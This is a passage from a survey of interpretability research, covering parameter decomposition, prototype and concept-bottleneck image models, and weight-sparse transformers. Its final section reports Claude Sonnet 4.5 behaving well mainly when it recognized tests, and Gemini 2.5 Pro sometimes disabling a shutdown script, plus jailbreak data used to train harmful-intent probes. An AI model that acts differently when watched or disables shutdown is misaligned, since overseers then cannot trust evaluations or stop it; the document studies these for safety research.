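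In the stochastic method, the predicted importance of each piece depends only on how strongly that piece responds to its input. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, point out that this ignores context. If "bank" occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences may get the same importance even if only one affects the model's output. Their importance network also takes the surrounding tokens as input. On a toy transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what came after it, their version recovered the expected two-step circuit. Five of the six weight matrices needed one piece each, and the sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token, needed 11.

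The importance network in the 2026 method is one large transformer that takes in the activations going into every matrix. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, while the matrices it helps to explain contain about 28 million. The importance network isn't part of the explanation, and the pieces still have to pass ablation tests. But any statement about when a piece matters depends on this network, which nobody has decomposed.

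### Ablations chosen to do damage

Random ablations can miss serious faults. Suppose the importance network marks 100 pieces as unneeded for a picture, and each one changes the score for "dog" by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards, so that together they cancel out. Setting their strengths at random typically shifts the score by about 0.3, but an adversary that keeps the 50 upward pieces and removes the others shifts it by 5.

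The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds such an adversary, a procedure that adjusts the values of $r$ to make the output as wrong as possible, much as feature visualization adjusts pixels to excite a neuron. The adversary can weaken only the pieces that the importance network has marked as unneeded, so if it succeeds, the marking was wrong. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without this step, an adversary could find ablations that made the output worse than random guessing.

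However, a test with an unrestricted adversary would be too strict. In a network with superposition, many unused circuits add a little interference that normally averages out, but an adversary could make it add up on a single input. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same strengths across a batch of texts. It can then still exploit a systematic fault, but has difficulty exploiting interference that varies from text to text. The researchers have no firm answer to how robust a decomposition should be.

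An easier test can be very misleading. For example, given "The princess lost", their language model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. A search that switched off as many pieces as it could left six, which were enough to raise the probability to 0.895. They form two readable pathways, one carrying femaleness forward from "princess" and one responding to "lost". But when the adversary could switch other pieces partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces produce the word but leave out whatever normally suppresses competing words.

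A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. One piece on the femaleness pathway also responds to scientific text that seems unrelated, so splitting the weights hasn't eliminated parts with several meanings.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back, and split the other 24 into pieces. Of the 38,912 pieces available, about 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 mattered for each token.

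The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. Its last column gives the fraction of the original training that the model had completed when its loss matched that of the pieces.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
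| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces marked as needed account for the behaviour of a much less capable model, even though the gap in loss is small, because late in training a small improvement takes a great deal of computation. With enough search steps, the adversary can also push the output far from the original. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original output, which is 0 for identical probabilities, was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, whereas guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens would score at most about 10.8.

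VPD's apparent advantage over transcoders disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both on the same objective. VPD had reached a lower loss for the same number of active parts, but it trains its parts to reproduce the model's final output, while the usual transcoder is trained only to reproduce a layer's activations. In the setting most favorable to transcoders, some raised the loss by only 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

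These transcoders did badly when conditions changed. Those trained on clean activations from the original model raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they were given activations containing each other's errors. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement. This is better evidence for the approach than the original comparison, because a part that does the same job as the one it replaces should keep working when its surroundings change slightly.

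To test whether the pieces were interpretable, the researchers gave a language model several passages in which a piece was active and one in which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model was about as accurate with pieces as with ordinary transcoder features, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. It was more accurate with pieces than with features from transcoders trained on the final output.

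Feature splitting seems to be less of a problem for VPD. When its developers varied the number of available pieces over an eightfold range, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by the count they used for this test. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. When they compared small and large decompositions, 57% of the features in the small version of one type of transcoder had more than one close match in the large version, compared with 2.7% of VPD's pieces.

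The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because VPD's pieces often have no close match in another run. The researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, or seeds, and measured how similar each piece was to its nearest counterpart, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles.

| What was compared across seeds | Average similarity |
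|---|---|
| VPD, pattern read ($v$) | 0.52 |
| VPD, pattern written ($u$) | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole piece | 0.28 |
| VPD before training, whole piece | 0.01 |
| Two types of transcoder trained on the final output | 0.44 and 0.35 |
| The same two types trained on activations | 0.81 and 0.61 |

The figure for whole pieces is low because the similarity of two rank-one pieces is the product of the similarities of their $u$'s and their $v$'s. If each of those is about 0.5, the pieces have a similarity of about 0.25. In the splitting test, a match counted as close only if the written patterns had a similarity above 0.5, which is more than the average between seeds. VPD thus finds a similar number of pieces each time, but not the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a space of equally good decompositions, and they care more about whether a decomposition is faithful than whether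 it is unique.

### Attention and a change made by hand

VPD's most distinctive result concerns attention layers, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each attention layer in this model has six heads working in parallel. A head computes a list of numbers, called the query, from the current token and compares it with a list, called the key, computed from each earlier token. It copies the most information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Researchers usually study one head at a time.

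In the second layer, one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix together direct attention to the most recent tokens. Both have substantial weights in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. The designers' division of the layer into heads is therefore a poor guide to how it does this job, just as the branches of InceptionV1 were a poor guide to its features.

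These two pieces matter for nearly every token, so they are hardly specialized. Another, more selective query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matters mainly when a matching key piece has responded to an earlier "it" or "there". The pair detects phrases such as "it is", but sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, using a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon. They replaced its $u$ with a direction that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but it had some effect on other text. For comparison, they trained a small adjustment to the same matrix with a standard method called LoRA. LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit when trained on 947 examples, but with 10 examples it had fewer near the emoticons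 and not in text elsewhere. They chose this task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons, and they call the example cherry-picked.

### Decomposing only part of the behaviour

Decomposing a whole network takes a lot of computation, so some researchers look only for the pieces behind a chosen behaviour. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf, and found 96 active pieces. Suppressing one or two directions taken from these pieces made the model much less likely to name the right sport, with little effect on the unrelated facts they tested.

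Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, argue that training on only two sentences leaves the pieces largely arbitrary, because such a small sample doesn't constrain what a piece does along most directions in activation space. Their method, published in July 2026, also trains on ordinary text. Each matrix gets an extra, unrestricted component for everything the chosen inputs don't need. This component stays on for ordinary text, but an adversary can weaken it for the chosen inputs, so the small pieces must account for those inputs on their own.

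They tried this on the four-layer model with CSS, the language that sets the layout of web pages. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 pieces. A model made of only these pieces behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on every other language tested. Many of the pieces also help process other text.

The most demanding test used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its token tables. The model had learned that Python programmers shorten the library names numpy and pandas to "np" and "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the $u$'s of two pairs of pieces, leaving the $v$'s unchanged. The model then completed the line for numpy with "pd" and the line for pandas with "np", and its output on most other text changed little. Training hadn't optimized the pieces for swapping, and these were the only pairs they tried, so the result is good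 evidence that the pieces correspond to something in the network. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorized sequences are an easy target. If a network has redundant ways to do a task, the method may also find only some of them.

When they decomposed the same model using only the two target lines, every piece had large side effects on other text. Christensen and Smith may have seen so few side effects because they checked a much narrower set of examples, though they also studied a different model.

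### Bringing activations back in

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (September 2026) dispute that weights can be divided without help from activations. A matrix can be split in many ways, so they use activations to choose among the splits. Their method learns sparse features and pieces of a weight matrix together, and each piece is active only when its paired feature is. Training also compares the pieces' output with that of the matrix itself, so the learning signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the network.

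They tested it on one matrix in each of three language models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with eight billion parameters. In an odd-one-out test where guessing scores 0.20, their pieces scored 0.57 on that model and VPD's scored 0.22. When they removed pieces to change a chosen feature, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces. For VPD the ratio was 0.9, which is no better than chance.

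Competitors ran these tests, and VPD's developers say that several of its settings need extensive tuning for each new model. Still, adding the local training signal to VPD barely helped on the larger models, so the source of the signal doesn't fully explain the difference. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder can also be treated as a way of splitting weights, and it scored 0.60 in the same test.

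Their method gives up much of what distinguished the approach, since it doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights or to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried both requirements and found mixed or harmful effects. The resulting pieces are easier to read and edit, but there is less assurance that nothing important has been left out.

### Image classifiers and the existence of mechanisms

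These experiments used toy networks and language models, not image classifiers, though Bushnaq and colleagues list vision models among those they would like to try next. In principle the method also applies to image classifiers, because a set of convolutional filters is a matrix too, with one row for each output channel and one column for each weight in a filter. A rank-one piece would detect one pattern in a patch of the input and write to a combination of channels, and its importance could vary across the image as it now varies across tokens.

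The curve detectors of InceptionV1 would be a useful test because people have already traced them by hand. If a decomposition recovered the known circuit and marked the many small weights as unneeded for pictures of curves, an adversary could check whether they are.

Even a successful split would leave much to explain. The diagrams that Bushnaq and colleagues draw show how strongly one piece influences another on a particular input, but nobody could run the model from them. They don't show how pieces combine when several feed the same neuron and its activation function transforms their sum nonlinearly. Bushnaq and colleagues also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is. In earlier runs, some rank-one pieces did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input matched $v$ positively or negatively, much like the two poles of a neuron in Cammarata's audits. The team added a penalty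 to discourage this but don't claim it is the best one.

The approach also assumes that networks contain mechanisms to find. Braun and colleagues described their goal as identifying a network's mechanisms, "if such mechanisms exist". The 2026 paper adds in a footnote that calling its pieces a network's true mechanisms requires accepting that networks larger than toys have any. Researchers knew the right answer for the toy networks and could check the pieces against it. In a trained language model, they can check only that the pieces behave as mechanisms should, and because different seeds give different pieces, more than one set may pass that check.

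## The view that separable parts must be built in during training

The methods described so far look for parts in a network that has already been trained. A designer can instead choose the kinds of parts in advance and train the network under that constraint. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

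### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

In Rudin's usage, an explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates an opaque one. It can't be completely faithful, because then it would be equivalent to the original and could replace it. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user can't tell in advance which cases those are.

An explanation can agree perfectly with a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model works. Suppose a model predicts new arrests from age and criminal history, and both are correlated with race in the data. An explanation that uses race could match the predictions closely, even though the model doesn't use race. For images, a saliency map highlights the pixels that influenced a label but doesn't show what the network did with them. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label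 "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

Her alternative is a model that people can read directly. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules for the same prediction. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from one Florida county, the list and COMPAS have similar true positive and false positive rates.

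CORELS searches for the list that minimizes

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it removes at least one percentage point of errors. Such problems are hard to solve exactly, but CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin therefore denies that accuracy and readability generally conflict. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. In *Search versus design*, Flint concludes that the real trade-off is between readability and ease of implementation, because a good search algorithm can be reused once someone has written it.

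### From tables of data to images

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that readable models exist. The *Rashomon set* of a problem contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Because finite data don't determine a single model, this set may be large and varied. Simpler functions can probably approximate some of its members, so the set probably contains a simple model too.

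The first step is sound. If a classifier's true accuracy is 95%, its measured accuracy on 1,000 test pictures has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Such a test could easily fail to distinguish it from a classifier half a point worse. But a large set of similarly accurate models needn't include a readable one. Rudin presents the conclusion as likely, not proven, and adds that the readable models may be hard to find.

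Rudin's best evidence comes from tables, where somebody has already chosen meaningful columns such as age and number of offences. Three rules can be enough because whoever chose the columns had already found many of the useful features. In a picture, a single pixel can't show whether there is a dog, and Rudin agrees that a model which uses only a few pixels makes no sense. An accurate image model has to compute features from the pixels before it can classify the picture.

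For images, then, the argument supports the weaker claim that some networks may be easier to understand than others that classify about equally well. The tiny retina networks of Clune and colleagues are consistent with this, since both modular and non-modular ones reached perfect scores.

Flint also objects that Rudin asks for models people can understand on sight, the way they understand a hammer. A 3D printer is hard to understand on sight but easy with a manual, and Flint would accept a complex model if its builders also produced an accurate manual. Flint would measure readability by the length of the shortest description in terms the reader already knows. This measure suits images better than a count of rules does, because "a dog's snout" is a short description of a complicated pattern of pixels.

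### Networks that compare pictures with examples

Rudin's proposal for images copies how experts explain a classification to one another, by pointing to part of a picture and comparing it with a known case. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built such a network, ProtoPNet, and trained it to recognize 200 bird species.

Ordinary convolutional layers first turn the picture into a grid of seven by seven positions, each with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. The network also stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a list of the same length. To compare a prototype $p$ with the numbers $z$ at one position, the network computes

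$$s = \log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite. The score is high when the two lists are close. The network keeps each prototype's highest score over the 49 positions, and a final layer adds up these scores with a separate set of weights for each species.

In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Each species' total is a weighted sum of the scores, and at the start of training the species' own prototypes have weight 1 and all others have weight −0.5. If these were the only two prototypes, the totals would be 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 for the clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53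 for Brewer's sparrow.

Training has three stages:

1. Gradient descent adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes. Besides the usual loss, one term pulls at least one patch of each picture towards a prototype of its own species, and another pushes its patches away from the prototypes of other species.
2. The program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture of the same species. Researchers can then show the actual patch, with no need to generate an image.
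3. The program readjusts the weights in the final layer.

The training pictures need only the name of the species, and nobody has to mark heads or wings.

Chen and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's accuracy as comparable to that of the same networks without prototypes. Several ProtoPNets combined match the accuracy of some of the best ordinary networks, but the explanation gets longer, since three of them would have 6,000 prototypes in total.

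Only the last step of the calculation is easy to follow. Flint points out that the early convolutional layers remain opaque. Those layers determine which patches count as similar. The display shows that a patch resembles a prototype but not whether the resemblance is in colour, texture or shape.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether image regions that the network scores as similar also look similar to people. They took correctly classified images of birds and altered the pixels by at most 8 parts in 255, too little for a person to notice. They chose the changes to make a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's stomach. The prototype then matched the stomach very strongly, while the network still classified the species correctly.

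Someone has to make such changes deliberately, and ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to them too. The second experiment is more worrying because it shows a failure that could happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their pictures as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint marks. After training on these pictures, the network gave much lower similarity scores to uncompressed versions that looked almost the same to a person, and its accuracy fell. It had learned to use the compression marks, although its explanations had pointed to parts of birds.

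Rudin had described a hospital's network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, and wrote that nobody would have missed this with an interpretable model. A prototype could have shown a visible word. Compression marks are harder to notice, because a person looking at the displayed patch sees only feathers even though the marks are there. Hoffmann and colleagues could make the prototypes more robust with extra training, but this lowered accuracy.

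*This looks like what?*, a 2025 review of such models, still uses ProtoPNet to introduce them. It gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple sum, the decision rests only on prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The bird experiments cast doubt only on the third.

### Networks that must name what they see

A concept bottleneck model has parts whose meanings are chosen before training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues train one part of a network to predict a list of concepts from a picture, and a second part to predict the label from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts include whether bone spurs are present, and the label is the severity of arthritis. For birds, the concepts include wing colour. A doctor who sees that the network has wrongly reported bone spurs can correct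 that entry, which an ordinary network doesn't have, and get a new answer.

The list of concepts limits what the network can do. If two breeds of dog have the same entries for every concept, the second part can't tell them apart. Ten yes-or-no concepts allow 1,024 combinations, barely enough to give each of ImageNet's thousand categories its own. This limit doesn't hold when a concept unit outputs a probability instead of a yes or no.

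Suppose the only concept is "floppy ears" and the network has to distinguish beagles from spaniels, which both have them. The unit can output 0.90 for beagles and 0.98 for spaniels. Both numbers count as a confident yes, so the concept looks correct, but the second part can separate the breeds with a threshold of 0.94. Researchers call this *leakage*. It also means that correcting a concept by hand can make the final answer wrong. If someone changes a beagle's 0.90 to the true value of 1, the network switches its answer to "spaniel".

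How much information leaks depends on how the two parts are trained. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes two versions. In joint training, both parts learn together, with one loss for the concepts and another for the label, so the label loss can push the first part to encode extra information in its concept predictions. In independent training, the second part sees only the true concept values, so it never learns to use the difference between 0.90 and 0.98. When the network is in use, though, the second part receives probabilities, which it did not see in training. A third option, sequential training, fixes the first part and trains the second on its predictions.

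Even without leakage, a concept unit can predict its labelled concept correctly without detecting it in the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept units back to the input image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. For example, a unit can predict wing colour without using the wing if the rest of the bird reveals the species, because birds of the same species tend to have similar wings.

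*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) still lists leakage among the weaknesses that new designs have to address. Newer concept bottleneck models no longer need people to mark every concept in every picture. One of them uses a language model to write the list of concepts, then trains each unit to match CLIP's score for how well its concept fits the picture. This saves work, but the units can be no more reliable than CLIP, which may give high scores to concepts that a picture doesn't contain.

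Researchers have also developed better tests of whether the predicted label depends on the concepts in the bottleneck. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) replaces the concept values with correct ones and then with wrong ones. If the label depends on the concepts, correct values should raise accuracy and wrong ones should lower it. Both effects should be smaller in a network that bypasses the bottleneck. The paper's own design loses more accuracy than a rival design when given wrong values, which is evidence that it depends more on its concepts.

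In 2020, Rudin and her colleagues Zhi Chen and Yijie Bei tried a lighter constraint. They replaced a standard component of an image network with one that makes a separate neuron respond to each chosen concept, such as "book" or "metal". According to Duke Today's *Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The ‘Black Box’*, the modified network recognized scenes as accurately as the original. The method does not constrain what the other neurons represent.

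The neurons' names can be misleading here too. In the early layers, a picture of an orange sunset strongly activated the neuron for "bed", apparently because that neuron responded to warm colours. In later layers, the picture strongly activated the neuron for "airplane" instead. The team treats this change as showing how the network develops its answer. But a neuron called "bed" that responds to a sunset fails the requirement that a part's short description be accurate.

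### Penalizing the output or the wiring

Another approach adds a penalty during training and lets the network find its own parts. The choice of what to penalize matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues introduced tree regularization in 2018 to train networks that a small decision tree can imitate. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. They used networks for medical prediction, and training favoured networks whose predictions a tree could reproduce with few questions.

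Flint hoped that such a network would be organized like a tree inside and was disappointed. The penalty, like the ordinary loss, depends only on the network's predictions, so it can't favour a neatly divided network over a tangled one that gives the same answers. On one task the tree's predictions matched the network's on about 85–90% of test cases. On the rest, where someone would most want to know what the network was doing, the tree gave the opposite answer. Rudin warns against this kind of second model, although here training has at least made the network easier to imitate.

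Brain-inspired modular training, which Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark proposed in 2023, penalizes the wiring itself. It gives every neuron a position in space and adds to the loss

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. From time to time the program also swaps the positions of neurons if that shortens their connections. Neurons that work together can therefore move close to one another, and long connections between groups tend to disappear.

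This resembles the connection penalty in the retina experiments, but it works with gradient descent. It also removes weight decay's bias toward many small weights. With absolute values, ten weights of 0.1 incur the same penalty as one weight of 1 if the distances are equal, so the penalty favors whichever arrangement has shorter connections. Liu, Gan and Tegmark tried it on small problems, including handwritten digits. As with the retina networks, someone still has to test whether the groups have separate functions.

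Bilinear layers make the arithmetic easier to read instead of limiting the number of connections. The ReLU step in a standard neuron makes it hard to say from the weights alone how two inputs will interact. A bilinear neuron multiplies two weighted sums:

$$a = (w\cdot x)(v\cdot x).$$

Suppose there are two pixels, with $w = (1, 1)$ and $v = (1, -1)$. The output is $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$, so the first pixel counts for the neuron and the second against it. With one such layer, the score for any label has the form

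$$x^{\top}Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Each $q_i$ is a pattern of pixels that can be displayed as an image, and $\lambda_i$ is how much a match raises or lowers the score. The formula is exact for every possible picture, and researchers can derive it from the weights without running any pictures through the network.

Pearce and colleagues (2024) applied this to small images of handwritten digits and clothing and found that a label's score depended mostly on a few interpretable patterns. But the calculation is this simple only for a single layer applied directly to the pixels. A second bilinear layer multiplies pairs of the first layer's outputs, giving products of four pixels, and a third gives products of eight. One list of patterns per label would not be enough to describe a network as deep as InceptionV1.

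### Transformers with almost all their weights removed

The most thorough attempt to build in separation so far is a set of language models from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained the models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

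OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains the reasoning. A neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, but in the paper's sparse networks it connects to a few dozen at most. With so few connections, it can't easily spread one concept over many channels. Unlike tree regularization, this constraint applies to the inside of the network and doesn't depend on its answers.

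Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still worked when each part of the rest of the model was fixed at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

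One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. With the circuit removed, the network can no longer do the task. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in this circuit, so even here explaining one task doesn't fully explain the components.

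A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. If each mark counts as 1, two brackets in 20 tokens average 0.1, but two in 200 tokens average only 0.01. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a very long nested list incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability also made this mistake. Predicting a mistake that nobody had looked for is much better evidence for an explanation than a tidy diagram. This circuit is less isolated, though, with 283 connections between its six channels and the rest of the network. Components left out of the description have another 1,217.

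*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But Drori also searched for a circuit that performs a nonsensical task, completing sentences with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about ten nodes for choosing "he" or "she". So the search can find circuits that the model doesn't use.

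In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori extracted the circuits using sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. When both had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong, apparently because they picked the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori blames the extraction method, not sparse training itself. He used a harsher form of ablation than Gao and colleagues, setting nodes to zero instead of to their average, and suspects this made the problem worse.

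In a later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid choosing tasks by asking whether a single weight has a short description that holds for all kinds of text. They set the weight to zero, find the words whose predictions change most, and have a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They count a rule as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, since otherwise a rule of "always" would pass.

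The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only those that passed reliably on ten more samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, same design and stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
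| Ordinary, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity, which raised the share of weights that passed by a factor of about six. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, roughly a quarter passed. But sparsity doesn't make every part readable. At least 85% of the surviving weights had no reliable short description, though some of them may do something simple that the language model failed to describe.

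### What the separation costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues say sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes both the limit on size and the extra computation as unsolved problems.

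Part of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. A matrix in which one weight in 1,000 is nonzero needs only a thousandth of the multiplications, but the fastest circuits on a graphics processor multiply whole blocks of numbers, zeros included. On the widely used H100 chip, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible circuits that could skip the zeros. Training also can't ignore the deleted weights, because it has to work out which of them might need to be restored. Better software would reduce the inefficiency, but Gao and colleagues argue that chips will always process scattered weights less efficiently than dense blocks.

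One way to avoid this drawback is to keep the ordinary network and train a sparse one to help explain it. Gao and colleagues add translators, called bridges, that convert each network's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to use the wrong mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect. Rudin opposes explaining one model with another, as this method does, but the bridges have to match the two networks at every layer, not only in their outputs.

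The image methods seem to lose much less accuracy, but they also constrain the network much less. ProtoPNet makes its last few steps readable and leaves the convolutional layers as they were. Concept bottlenecks fix the meaning of one layer, but that layer can still carry information beyond its assigned meaning. In both cases, accuracy stays high partly because unreadable layers still do most of the computation. These results therefore don't show that a fully separable image classifier would be nearly as accurate as an ordinary one. The sparse language models suggest a large loss of performance, but for a different kind of network and task. In the retina experiments, by contrast, limiting the connections improved performance, but on a problem that splits neatly in two.

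If Cammarata is right that the readable neurons in his retrained InceptionV1 were a by-product of better design, the network gained them without losing accuracy. That would weaken the case for forcing neurons to be readable, but it would not show that they have few connections, as they do after weight-sparse training. A sparse version of an image classifier would help settle how much the many small connections to its curve detectors matter, because the network would have to do without most of them and researchers could measure how far accuracy fell.

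## The view that a full decomposition is the wrong target

Some people think researchers should look inside a network only as far as a question requires, because most questions worth asking don't need a full decomposition. For example, knowing about one kind of neuron was enough to explain why a paper label stuck on an apple could mislead CLIP. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both had teams working towards full decomposition, and both have changed their approach.

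### Two questions answered without a parts list

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. Their main example concerns Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers want, unexpectedly fell to 0% in Anthropic's tests. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one.

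Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. They derived a direction for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and when they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This direction worked best, although Nanda and colleagues would have predicted that years of work on sparse autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier.

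How to interpret the 8% depends on what else that direction contains. If the direction also contains something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they say researchers have to check for it.

In their other example, the researchers didn't look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

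### A practical test for sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. This taught the team little, because nobody knew how small the error had to be. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing them instead on a task that was useful in its own right, detecting harmful intent in requests to a language model.

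For comparison they used a linear probe, which computes one score from a layer's activations $x$:

$$s = w\cdot x + b$$

A probe is a single direction fitted to one question, and it leaves the rest of the layer unexplained. Training sets the probe's parameters, $w$ and $b$, so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low. The rival detectors could use only a few entries from an autoencoder's dictionary.

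Smith and colleagues expected the dictionary to do better than an ordinary probe when conditions changed. A probe that can use every number in a layer may pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and they thought a detector restricted to a few meaningful dictionary entries would do this less. They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 requests to Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, and tested them on 3,850 requests from other collections. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying, and the test requests used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless requests only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

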